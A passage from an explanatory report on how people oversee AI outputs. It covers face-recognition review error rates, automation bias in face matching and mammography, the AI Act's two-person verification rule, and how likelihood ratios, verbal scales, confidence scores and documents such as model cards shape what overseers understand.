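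Individual passport staff in the 2015 study scored from 20 to 85 per cent, so an agency could already test its staff on lists with known answers and give the work to those who score best. It could also mix known matches into the daily workload, as White and colleagues suggest, which would measure real error rates and could give reviewers the feedback they lack.

### Ten frauds in 10,000 applications

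The researchers put the applicant in half of the lists because they had limited time to collect data. Real fraud is much rarer. One estimate in their paper is one passport application in 400. When a reviewer's target is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, 10 of them fraudulent, and the software lists the true match 90 per cent of the time. Nine of the frauds then reach the reviewer with the right face on the list, and no reviewer can find the right face for the tenth. Suppose also that the reviewer has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. Then:

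frauds found = 10 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 5.4

innocent applicants flagged = 9,990 × 0.3 = 2,997

Only about one flag in 556 marks a real fraud. Both rates are assumptions, and rather generous ones, since this reviewer would have scored 65 per cent on White and colleagues' test. A better reviewer, with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, might have scored 85 per cent, as high as the best individual among the passport staff.

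The office could also add a second, equally accurate reviewer and act only when both pick the same face. If their errors are independent and two fooled reviewers always pick the same lookalike, the rates multiply. Two reviewers with false-alarm rates of 10 per cent would then wrongly agree on 1 per cent of innocent applicants.

| Arrangement | Frauds found, out of 10 | Innocent applicants flagged | Share of flags that are frauds |
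|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer (60% hits, 30% false alarms) | 5.4 | 2,997 | 1 in 556 |
| Two such reviewers who must agree | 3.2 | 899 | 1 in 279 |
| One better reviewer (80% hits, 10% false alarms) | 7.2 | 999 | 1 in 140 |
| Two better reviewers who must agree | 5.8 | 100 | 1 in 18 |

A better reviewer catches more frauds and flags fewer innocent people. Requiring a second reviewer to agree also protects innocent people, but it misses more frauds. The office could instead act on a flag from either reviewer, which would catch more frauds, but with the weaker pair it would flag about 5,100 innocent people. The figures for two reviewers assume that their errors are independent, which is a strong assumption because much of the difficulty lies in the photographs, and both reviewers see the same ones. If half of the lookalikes who fool one of the better reviewers also fool the other, 500 innocent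 applicants stay flagged instead of 100.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants had to notice when a photo ID showed somebody else. They missed 25 per cent of these cases when half of the IDs were false, and nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. Reviewers who rarely see a true match will probably become reluctant to pick any face, so a working office may flag far fewer than 2,997 innocent people but also find fewer than five frauds.

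### What the reviewer sees besides the faces

Face recognition software often shows a score beside each candidate, and sometimes what the police know about the person. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested whether these details sway reviewers. In two trials with different faces, 149 American adults compared a surveillance image of a criminal suspect with three candidates, all presumably innocent.

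In one task the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated whichever face had the 98 as most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the face with the 84. But the scores made no difference when participants had to name the perpetrator, and each candidate got about a third of the choices. In the other task the researchers randomly assigned biographical details. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the robbery and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the participants who picked somebody, 51 per cent chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, and 26 per cent chose the man said to have been in prison.

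This doesn't prove that stories sway people more than numbers do, because the second task may also have been harder. All the faces in the first task were white and all those in the second were black, and most participants were white. People find it harder to match faces of another race, and harder judgements are easier to bias. Most participants also failed an attention check, which may be why so many picked a man with a perfect alibi. They had no experience as examiners, but untrained people run real searches too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit that found nearly 60,000 face recognition searches by untrained users at seven federal agencies.

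A plain verdict has an effect too. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave volunteers pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people", and told some that a computer had made the decision and others that a human had. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell matching from non-matching pairs from how much similarity they demand before they answer "same". The first quantity, written d′, comes from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

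d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Volunteers who saw no label had a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. With the label "same" the rates were 72 and 25 per cent, and with "different" they were 66 and 17 per cent. The d′ values were too close to show any loss of ability. The label shifted the threshold, so people accepted weaker evidence for whichever answer it suggested.

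The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a human, even though the volunteers distrusted other people's judgement more. Automation bias may therefore be part of a more general tendency to favour an answer that has already been given. Telling people to ignore the label may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which participants followed on-screen labels even after researchers told them not to. In the paper's own study, time pressure increased reliance on the algorithm.

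Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and biographical details, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer could still change the decision afterwards, but the change would be on record.

### The two-person rule in the AI Act

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires that two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" a remote biometric identification. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistake can deprive people of their liberty, but only if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate.

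The word "separately" matters most. If the second person knows what the first decided, Howard and colleagues' result suggests that the second verdict will shift towards the first, and the figures in the last row of the table no longer apply. The article doesn't say that the second person must be unaware of the first one's answer or of the software's score. An agency that wants two independent checks will have to add that condition itself and decide what counts as competence and training. Two passport officers who had taken a half-day course might satisfy the text, although the course would not have improved their accuracy.

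A witness can confirm a face recognition system's mistake, as happened in New York. The city's police send searches to a specialist unit that reviews the matches, and a possible match is supposed to be only a lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Trevis Williams was still wrongly arrested. After the software suggested him, the victim picked him out of a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. The software had selected Williams because his face resembled the one in the image, and the same resemblance can fool a witness, so the line-up was not an independent check. The independent evidence was his height and weight, which did not fit her description.

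As of March 2026, the federation had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition. Several involved poor images or investigators who skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi. Either better face matching or ordinary detective work would have prevented some of these arrests.

### An algorithm as the second checker

If a second check works best when its errors are different from the first's, an algorithm may be a better partner for a human than another human. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 184 people, including 87 examiners and 13 super-recognisers, 20 difficult pairs of photographs to judge. They also tested four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs. NIST, the American standards institute that led the study,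 reports that combining two examiners' judgements improved accuracy, but combining one examiner's judgements with the best algorithm's improved it more.

The examiners in this study never saw the algorithm's answers, and the researchers combined the two sets of judgements only afterwards. NIST noted at the time that forensic casework didn't combine examiners and algorithms in this way.

People who are shown an algorithm's answers can still do worse than the algorithm alone. Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches, along with the real output of an algorithm that got every pair right. The participants knew that it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on earlier pairs. None of them got a perfect score, though they could have by copying the algorithm. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* also reports that the average person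 with an algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone, although a more skilled subgroup beat it. People who trusted automation more gained more from the help.

These results complicate the case for human oversight. A reviewer who copies a very good algorithm will score higher than one who thinks independently, but will catch none of its mistakes. Experiments that reward accuracy therefore give higher scores for deference, even though an overseer is needed for the rare cases when deferring is wrong.

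*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* argues that people will find an algorithm's false matches harder to spot than its missed matches. A missed match often has a visible cause, such as a face mask or a poor image, whereas a false match usually involves two people who also look alike to the reviewer. The argument is plausible, and if it is right, human review is weakest against the kind of error that leads to wrongful arrests. However, the paper calls for research that measures the two kinds of error separately.

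### Wrong advice on mammograms

Radiologists train for much longer than passport officers, and biopsies and later scans can show them whether they were right. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this training and feedback protect them from bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system, but 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

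When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct in 20 per cent of cases, the moderately experienced in 25 per cent and the very experienced in 46 per cent. Experience helped here but not in the passport office, perhaps because radiologists get feedback. Even so, the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Only five radiologists were in that group, and radiologists in a real clinic would probably stop trusting a system that was wrong as often as this one.

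The best evidence that radiologists and AI can do well together comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still decided whom to call back. In results from 2025, AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and required 44 per cent fewer readings.

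The number of interval cancers is a more telling measure than the number of cancers found by screening, since some of those found would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are diagnosed between one screening and the next, and often include tumours that the screening missed. In the trial's later results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial's aim was only to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, which it did. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups.

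MASAI is compatible with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues because it compared two complete ways of organising screening and didn't measure how often radiologists noticed the software's errors. The radiologists may have followed bad advice as readily as the readers in the experiment, but received it less often. The trial also used the software to decide which scans needed a second reader, which doesn't depend on readers resisting wrong suggestions.

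### When the combination beats its parts

Face matching and mammography could be unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments across many tasks, each measuring the performance of humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and the results varied a great deal between experiments.

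Much of this variation depended on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when the humans were better, but adding humans to a better-performing AI tended to make the result worse, as in the face-matching studies with recent algorithms. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it. Human-AI combinations also did worse on decisions, such as classifying an image, than on creating content, and most oversight consists of decisions.

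An average over experiments can't show that a human check is useless in a particular office. Few of the experiments divided the work between human and machine in advance, as MASAI did. In most, the human saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is how many organisations arrange oversight. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so a human who lowers it slightly may still be useful if the remaining errors do less harm.

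Newer face-matching research is moving towards dividing the work between algorithms and human reviewers. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* finds that algorithms alone still outperform most people, even those with the algorithm's help. It suggests sending reviewers only the pairs whose scores fall close to the cut-off between match and mismatch, where more of the algorithm's errors occur. It also mentions showing the algorithm's answer only after the reviewer has decided, or only on request.

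Routing by score would spare reviewers thousands of easy cases and make errors more common among the cases they do see. But the same paper points out that even very accurate algorithms sometimes match two people of different sexes or races. Almost anyone would notice such a mistake, but no reviewer will see the pair if its score is far from the cut-off.

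## How does the way an output is displayed change what people understand?

Reviewers in the face-matching experiments received the software's answer as a score or a plain verdict. The same answer could also be shown as a colour, a phrase or a ratio, and people draw quite different conclusions from each. Much of the evidence for this comes from courts and climate reports, where experts have long had to express uncertainty in standard wording.

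### One result, four displays

Suppose the police have a recording of a threatening phone call, and a program compares the caller's voice with a suspect's. The program calculates that the similarities it found are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect made the call than if somebody else did. This number is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival:

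likelihood ratio = p(evidence, if the suspect made the call) ÷ p(evidence, if somebody else did)

Suppose also that 10,000 people could have made the call and that nothing else points to the suspect. The detective might see any of these displays:

| Display | What the detective sees | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "9% chance that the suspect made the call" | The recording helps to clear the suspect |
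| Verbal category | "Strong support" | The suspect probably made the call |
| Colour | A red marker | The program has identified the caller |
| Likelihood ratio | "1,000 times more probable if the suspect made the call" | There is a 99.9% chance that he made it |

The 9 per cent figure is correct, but it doesn't show how much the recording raised the suspect's chance of being the caller. That chance was 0.01 per cent before the comparison, so he is now about 900 times as likely to be the caller, and a detective who sees only a low number may drop him. The figure also goes out of date as soon as the police learn anything else about the caller.

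A colour shows only that a number has crossed a threshold that somebody chose, as on the Dutch crime maps. It doesn't show by how much, or which two hypotheses the program compared.

### How 1,000 turns into 9 per cent

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining new evidence with what was known before:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. One caller among 10,000 possible people gives prior odds of 1 to 9,999, so:

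posterior odds = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 1,000 ≈ 0.1

posterior probability = 0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9 per cent

Counting people gives the same answer. About ten of the 9,999 people who didn't make the call would match this well by coincidence. If the real caller's voice is certain to match too, the suspect is one of about eleven people who fit.

A reader who mistakes the 1,000 for the posterior odds will calculate a probability of 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9 per cent. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given the evidence. The 99.9 per cent would be right only if the prior odds had been even. If phone records had already narrowed the field to ten people, the same voice comparison would give about 99 per cent. The program can't determine the prior odds, which is the main argument for having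 it report the ratio and leaving the prior odds to whoever knows the rest of the case.

How often people commit the fallacy depends on how researchers test for it. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) had 541 people read an expert's account of a DNA or shoeprint match and judge whether certain interpretations of it were correct. The account used a likelihood ratio, a verbal category or a *random match probability*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person would also match. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) report in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, a review of 17 papers, that 86 per cent of the people who read a likelihood ratio accepted at least one fallacious interpretation, compared with 78 per cent for match probabilities and 26 per cent for verbal categories. In another experiment, however, the rate for verbal categories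 was 84 per cent.

These high rates may come from the task, since people who have just read "100 times more probable" may approve any sentence with "100 times" in it. Other researchers asked people for their own estimates before and after the evidence, and between 2 and 17 per cent gave answers that fit the fallacy. That is still a lot of jurors, but it doesn't support the common fear that nearly everyone gets this wrong.

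Warnings may not help much. Experts in England and Wales can add a standard paragraph from the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which explains that strong support for a proposition doesn't make it more likely to be true than the alternative. In a 2025 experiment that Morrison and colleagues describe, 13 per cent of people who watched video testimony explaining what a likelihood ratio means committed the fallacy, compared with 17 per cent of those who got no explanation. The researchers did not count this as evidence that the explanation worked. The regulator's paragraph is worded differently and might do better, but somebody should test it before courts rely on it.

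### Seven steps from "no support" to "extremely strong"

Many forensic experts avoid the numbers and report a verbal category. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, or ENFSI, published a guideline for such reports. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes it as part of an effort to bring nearly sixty European laboratories to the same method. It offers two ways of wording each step:

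| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition | How probable the findings are if the first proposition is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no support either way | no assistance in addressing the issue |
| 2–10 | weak support | slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | moderate support | more probable |
| 100–1,000 | moderately strong support | appreciably more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | strong support | much more probable |
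| 10,000–1,000,000 | very strong support | far more probable |
| 1,000,000 and above | extremely strong support | exceedingly more probable |

The voice comparison's likelihood ratio of 1,000 just reaches "strong support", although there is a 91 per cent chance that somebody else made the call. Both statements are true because "strong support" describes the evidence, whereas most readers want to know how likely it is that the suspect made the call.

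ENFSI presents the scale as an example and lets laboratories choose their own terms. But each laboratory must use one scale for all its work, so that "strong" means the same for glass as for DNA. The expert should choose a number first, then look up the matching phrase. Where no data exist, the number may come from the expert's experience, provided the expert can justify it and the file records the basis. This is a weakness because the same phrase can stand for a calculation or a guess. Morrison and colleagues cite a test in which handwriting experts estimated how common certain handwriting features were, and were off by 20 percentage points on average.

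*Perception problems of the verbal scale*, an early test of such a scale, asked 400 volunteers how strong the expressions sounded in extracts from expert statements, and reported "serious misunderstandings". Morrison and colleagues also note that none of the studies they reviewed tested the wording in the right-hand column of the table. They consider this wording logically better than the alternative because it compares the probability of the findings under both propositions. The Netherlands Forensic Institute gives this kind of wording as its example of normal practice.

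### Weak evidence that counts for the other side

Verbal descriptions of evidence cause the worst problem when the evidence is weak. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which students and online volunteers received expert evidence of different strengths. People who saw a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which is slightly incriminating, thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, as NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* recounts. But people who saw the verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" support, thought him *less* likely to be guilty, an effect that Martire and colleagues call the *weak evidence effect*.

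A later experiment by Martire's group compared ways of preventing it. The share of people who took weak evidence for guilt as evidence of innocence was:

- 64 per cent with the phrase alone
- 38 per cent with a cross marked on a line between the two hypotheses
- 32 per cent with the phrase and the whole verbal scale, including the number ranges
- 13 per cent with the likelihood ratio as a number

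Readers can take "weak support" for one proposition as support for the other. Showing them the whole scale halves this problem, presumably because they can see that "weak" is above neutral. Showing the number works even better. ENFSI had anticipated this misreading and, in a note under its table, tells experts to add a comment wherever it might occur.

In one of the 2013 experiments, the effect didn't appear when the evidence weakly supported the defendant's side. This may be because people hear "weak" as a criticism of the prosecution, which they expect to present its best evidence. If that guess is right, it matters for AI alerts too. For example, a hospital system might estimate a patient's risk of a complication at 2 per cent, ten times the usual rate, and display "low risk". A nurse who expects an alert to mean trouble may worry less about this patient than about one with no alert.

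### Misunderstanding or disbelief?

Most people in these studies adjusted their beliefs too little in response to the evidence, which is the opposite error to the prosecutor's fallacy. Researchers measure this by dividing a person's odds after seeing the evidence by their odds before, which gives the likelihood ratio the person effectively used. According to Morrison and colleagues, a stated ratio of 1 million often produced a median effective ratio below 10. This happened whether the strength of the evidence was expressed in numbers or in words. A detective who treated the voice comparison as a ratio of 10 would put the suspect's chance at about 0.1 per cent, when it should be 9 per cent.

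Part of this apparent failure to understand may be reasonable. A match probability of 1 in a million covers only the chance of a coincidental match. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laboratory mixed up the samples and reported a false match, the true likelihood ratio is about 1,000, not a million. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely they thought a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up was, then calculated how much the evidence should have changed each person's mind given those beliefs. Participants gave DNA evidence about the right weight by this measure, but gave shoeprints too little.

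The way researchers asked the questions also explains some of the shortfall. Many studies asked about guilt when the evidence concerned only the source of a trace. Some asked for a number between 0 and 100, which may discourage answers such as 99.9. Someone who answers in whole numbers and avoids claiming certainty can move at most from 1 to 99 per cent, an effective ratio of only 9,801.

In one experiment, people responded about the same way to likelihood ratios of 5 and 55, and about the same way to ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort evidence into "not much" and "a lot", with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. If they are right, a seven-step scale is finer than its readers can use. Match probabilities can also mislead, because a smaller probability means stronger evidence. When researchers asked people to compare two of them, 18 per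 cent thought that 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't show which format is best. Numbers protect against the weak evidence effect, words may protect against the prosecutor's fallacy, and no format got people to update their beliefs correctly.

### What readers make of "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, officially defines the probability words it uses. "Very likely" means more than 90 per cent, "likely" more than 66, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. This makes the IPCC a good test of standardisation, because researchers can compare readers' interpretations with the definitions.

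The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries to read eight sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability the authors meant. His university, Fordham, reports that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent. They also read the other terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, underestimating probable outcomes and overestimating improbable ones. Among volunteers who saw only the words, answers matched the official definitions just 27 per cent of the time.

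A second group saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". Their answers matched the definitions 40 per cent of the time, and the rate doubled for the most extreme words. It is strange that most answers still missed the printed range. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporters for a science news site, that people may have let their own views of the climate influence their answers. As in the experiments with mock jurors, a reader who understands the claim but doubts it can look like one who has misread it.

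Verma and colleagues also asked two IPCC authors whether they would change the format. One welcomed the study. The other saw no need, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the wording. But the lack of objections doesn't show that policymakers understood the wording, because someone who wrongly believes "very likely" means 70 per cent would see no reason to object.

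The IPCC's definitions may be part of the problem, because they overlap. "Likely" officially covers 66 to 100 per cent, which includes all of "very likely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with the scale American intelligence agencies use, which has no overlaps. The 924 participants read sentences from intelligence reports in one of four formats, and gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the authors meant. The researchers then measured the overlap between each answer and the official range, as a share of the total range the two covered. If the official range is 5–20 per cent and a reader answers 1–15, the two share 10 of 19 points, or 53 per cent.

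The average overlap was 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent with the numbers in brackets. (The 66 per cent isn't comparable with Budescu's 40, which is a different measure.) Putting the numbers in a table behind a link, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made little difference, probably because most people didn't look at them. Budescu's participants opened the linked table about one time in eight, and in a pilot for the later study only 4 of 12 people noticed the pop-up box. Designers of AI dashboards often put the meaning of a score behind an information icon, and these results suggest that most users will never see it.

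Official dictionaries also disagree with each other. "Very unlikely" means below 10 per cent for the IPCC but 5 to 20 per cent for American intelligence, so a 15 per cent risk is "unlikely" in an IPCC report and "very unlikely" in an American intelligence report. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three definitions of "likely": 66 to 90 per cent at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 at the IPCC and 60 to 90 at NATO. *Lost in translation?* points out that publishing reports in several languages adds another source of variation.

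Two phrases for the same probability can leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Readers thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one described as having "a small probability", and they judged the statement to be less firmly based on evidence. The IPCC recommends the negative phrase, "unlikely". A dictionary that gives each phrase only a probability therefore doesn't standardize everything readers take from the phrase.

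### Ninety per cent of what?

AI systems more often display a confidence score than a likelihood ratio. In the face-matching experiment with randomly assigned scores, people saw a face as more similar to the suspect's when it had the highest score, but they were no more likely to pick it. A more basic difficulty is that the percentage may not measure what people need to decide. At Kenwood High School, 90 per cent was the software's estimate of how likely an object was to be a gun, which was little help in deciding whether to call the police.

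A score can also be accurate in testing and badly wrong in use. Engineers call a system *calibrated* if, of all the outputs with a score of 90 per cent, about 90 per cent are right. Imagine a detector that is calibrated on test images of which half contain a gun. The prior odds in the test are even, so a score of 90 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Now install it where one flagged object in 1,000 is a gun, and assume that guns and harmless objects look the same as they did in the test:

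posterior odds = (1 ÷ 999) × 9 ≈ 0.009

The chance that the object is a gun is about 0.9 per cent, but the screen still shows 90. The display is working correctly, and looking longer at the image won't reveal the mistake. Somebody has to recalibrate the score for the place where it will be used, or show how often alerts with that score have been right there.

Chatbots express confidence in ordinary prose, usually with no official table defining words like "probably". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. People who read the model's normal explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were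 no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgement improved, and not merely their trust, because they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This approach depends on the internal confidence being a good guide to accuracy.

### Explanations that people like

Many AI systems also list the features that influenced an output, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with such information. The doctors imagined using an AI system to help choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to help place students in computer science courses. The researchers collected 60 different actions, including phoning a pharmacist, opening a patient's record and asking for more details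 about the system.

Some of the 60 actions were changes of mind. When asked what they would do after seeing which variables the model used, one doctor couldn't think of anything and answered, "I think I would trust the application more." That trust would have grown whether or not the model deserved it. Fred, the Dutch intelligence officer, wanted reasons so that he could choose between a patrol and advice about locks, which gives designers something to test. Mansi and colleagues propose that developers write down which action each piece of information should lead to and check whether users take it. Their evidence comes from interviews about imaginary cases, so it shows only what people expect to do.

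Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) tried to measure understanding more carefully in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Austria's employment agency had planned to use an algorithm that sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work. Those with medium chances would have got the usual support, those with high chances less, and those with low chances a referral elsewhere. The researchers explained this system to 30 people through written text, a conversation or an interactive display, all containing the same information. They then asked the participants to describe the system in their own words and discuss whether it was fair.

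The conversation involved participants more and showed the researchers more clearly what participants had and hadn't understood. All of them could discuss the algorithm's fairness, though how well they argued depended on how well they understood it. This method would reveal when someone feels informed but can't explain anything, which a satisfaction survey would miss. But the study had no group without an explanation and wasn't designed to measure effect sizes, so it can't show how much any of the three formats improved understanding.

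### Making people judge first

A display can also control when people see the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. An AI system suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion straight away, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it.

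These three obstacles reduced *overreliance*, or accepting wrong suggestions, compared with showing people the suggestion and the explanation together. Participants also liked the system less with the obstacles, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

This unpopularity is a serious practical obstacle. Most of the Dutch police data professionals who discussed how to test a system put user satisfaction first, and an agency that chose displays on that basis would probably reject the ones that best protect against the system's errors. Courts may have a similar problem. An earlier review that Morrison and colleagues quote found that jurors may prefer to hear numbers, though they don't understand them well.

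Findings about choosing meals may not apply to reading mammograms, and a person who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up when the AI is right. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer also takes time that somebody handling an urgent alert doesn't have. It makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm and a minute's delay wouldn't, as in checking a face match before an arrest.

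### One scale or many?

American DNA analysts who drafted guidelines for a group called SWGDAM argued for a single verbal scale, so that the same words stand for the same numbers in every laboratory. ENFSI requires this consistency within a laboratory. Thompson and Newman, however, conclude that the best format may differ between disciplines. Their participants' verdicts varied with the strength of DNA evidence in every format, but with the strength of shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a match probability.

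Fitting the format to each forensic discipline would help jurors understand each piece of evidence but make it harder to compare the pieces. A juror who hears "1 in 100" about a shoeprint and "moderately strong support" about DNA can't tell that the two are equally strong. An overseer who handles alerts from several AI systems in one shift has the same problem, and comparing alerts is a large part of the job.

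Fitting the format to each reader looks attractive because readers differ so much. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* find that each person uses a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but one person's "likely" may start at 50 per cent and another's at 75. As a compromise, Wintle and colleagues collected what people already mean by each phrase and set the official probability ranges to match. This should reduce the average error, but neither this nor any other dictionary that consists only of words can help readers whose usage is far from the average.

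People also pass outputs on to readers the display's designer didn't anticipate, as when the Kenwood alert reached the responding officers as a report of an armed person. This is a reason to keep the hypothesis, the number and the standard phrase together in one fixed sentence that stays with the output, while letting the explanation around it vary. In Budescu's study, adding numbers to the words led readers in different countries and languages to interpret them more similarly, and people who prefer words still had them.

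For the voice comparison, the core might read: "This result is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect made the call than if somebody else did (strong support). If 10,000 people could have made it, the chance that he did is about 9 per cent; if only ten could have, about 99 per cent." Nobody has tested this wording, and an older experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would help. In that experiment, 9 per cent of people who got a chart for converting prior probabilities into posterior ones committed the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 8 per cent of people without the chart. But readers have to find the right row in a chart, while this wording gives them the probabilities directly. It would at least stop them from thinking that the voice comparison had settled the matter by itself.

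## What do standard documents about an AI system tell its overseers?

A score on a screen leaves out the system's track record, which the developer usually puts in a document written for all users. The document can describe how the system behaves in general, but the developer wrote it before the overseer's case came up.

### Three formats

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), most of them at Google, proposed the *model card* in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. This short document has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. One of their example cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were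 wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

The *Model Facts* label is a one-page document for clinicians, who rarely have time for a technical one. Sendak, Gao and colleagues at Duke University introduced it in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020). Like the leaflet in a box of medicine, the label includes directions and warnings, such as where not to use the model and when to stop using it.

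Article 13 of the EU's AI Act creates a legal duty but doesn't provide a template. From December 2027 at the earliest, providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover, where relevant:

- the intended purpose and the accuracy users can expect
- known circumstances that may lower the accuracy or put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
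- performance for particular groups of people, and details of the input and training data
- information that helps users interpret the output, and the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for
- planned changes, maintenance, expected lifetime, and how to collect and read the system's logs

These instructions go to the organisation using the system, which has to follow them. Article 13 doesn't require anyone to show them to the person looking at an output.

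### A label at the bedside

Sendak, Gao and colleagues filled in their label for the model behind Sepsis Watch. Nurses at Duke pass its risk scores on to emergency physicians. Suppose the model has flagged a 70-year-old woman in the emergency department, and the nurse has the label in hand.

| Field | What the label gives | What the nurse can decide about this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Probability that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours | What the score means and how soon it goes out of date |
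| Target population | Adults in Duke's emergency department | The model is meant for patients like her |
| Input data | Demographics, laboratory results, vital signs and medications from the health record | Whether to check the record for a missing or wrong entry |
| Training data | Duke University Hospital, October 2014 to December 2015 | Whether she has an illness the model can't have learned about, such as Covid-19 |
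| Performance | At a threshold that catches 60 per cent of cases, 20 per cent of flags are right | Most flags are false alarms, but hers may not be |
| Inappropriate settings | Intensive care, or after a first episode of sepsis in the same stay | Whether to disregard the score altogether |
| Clinical rationale | None, because the model is not interpretable | That she has to look for the reasons herself |
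| When to stop using it | If staff raise concerns or the data change substantially | Nothing about this patient |

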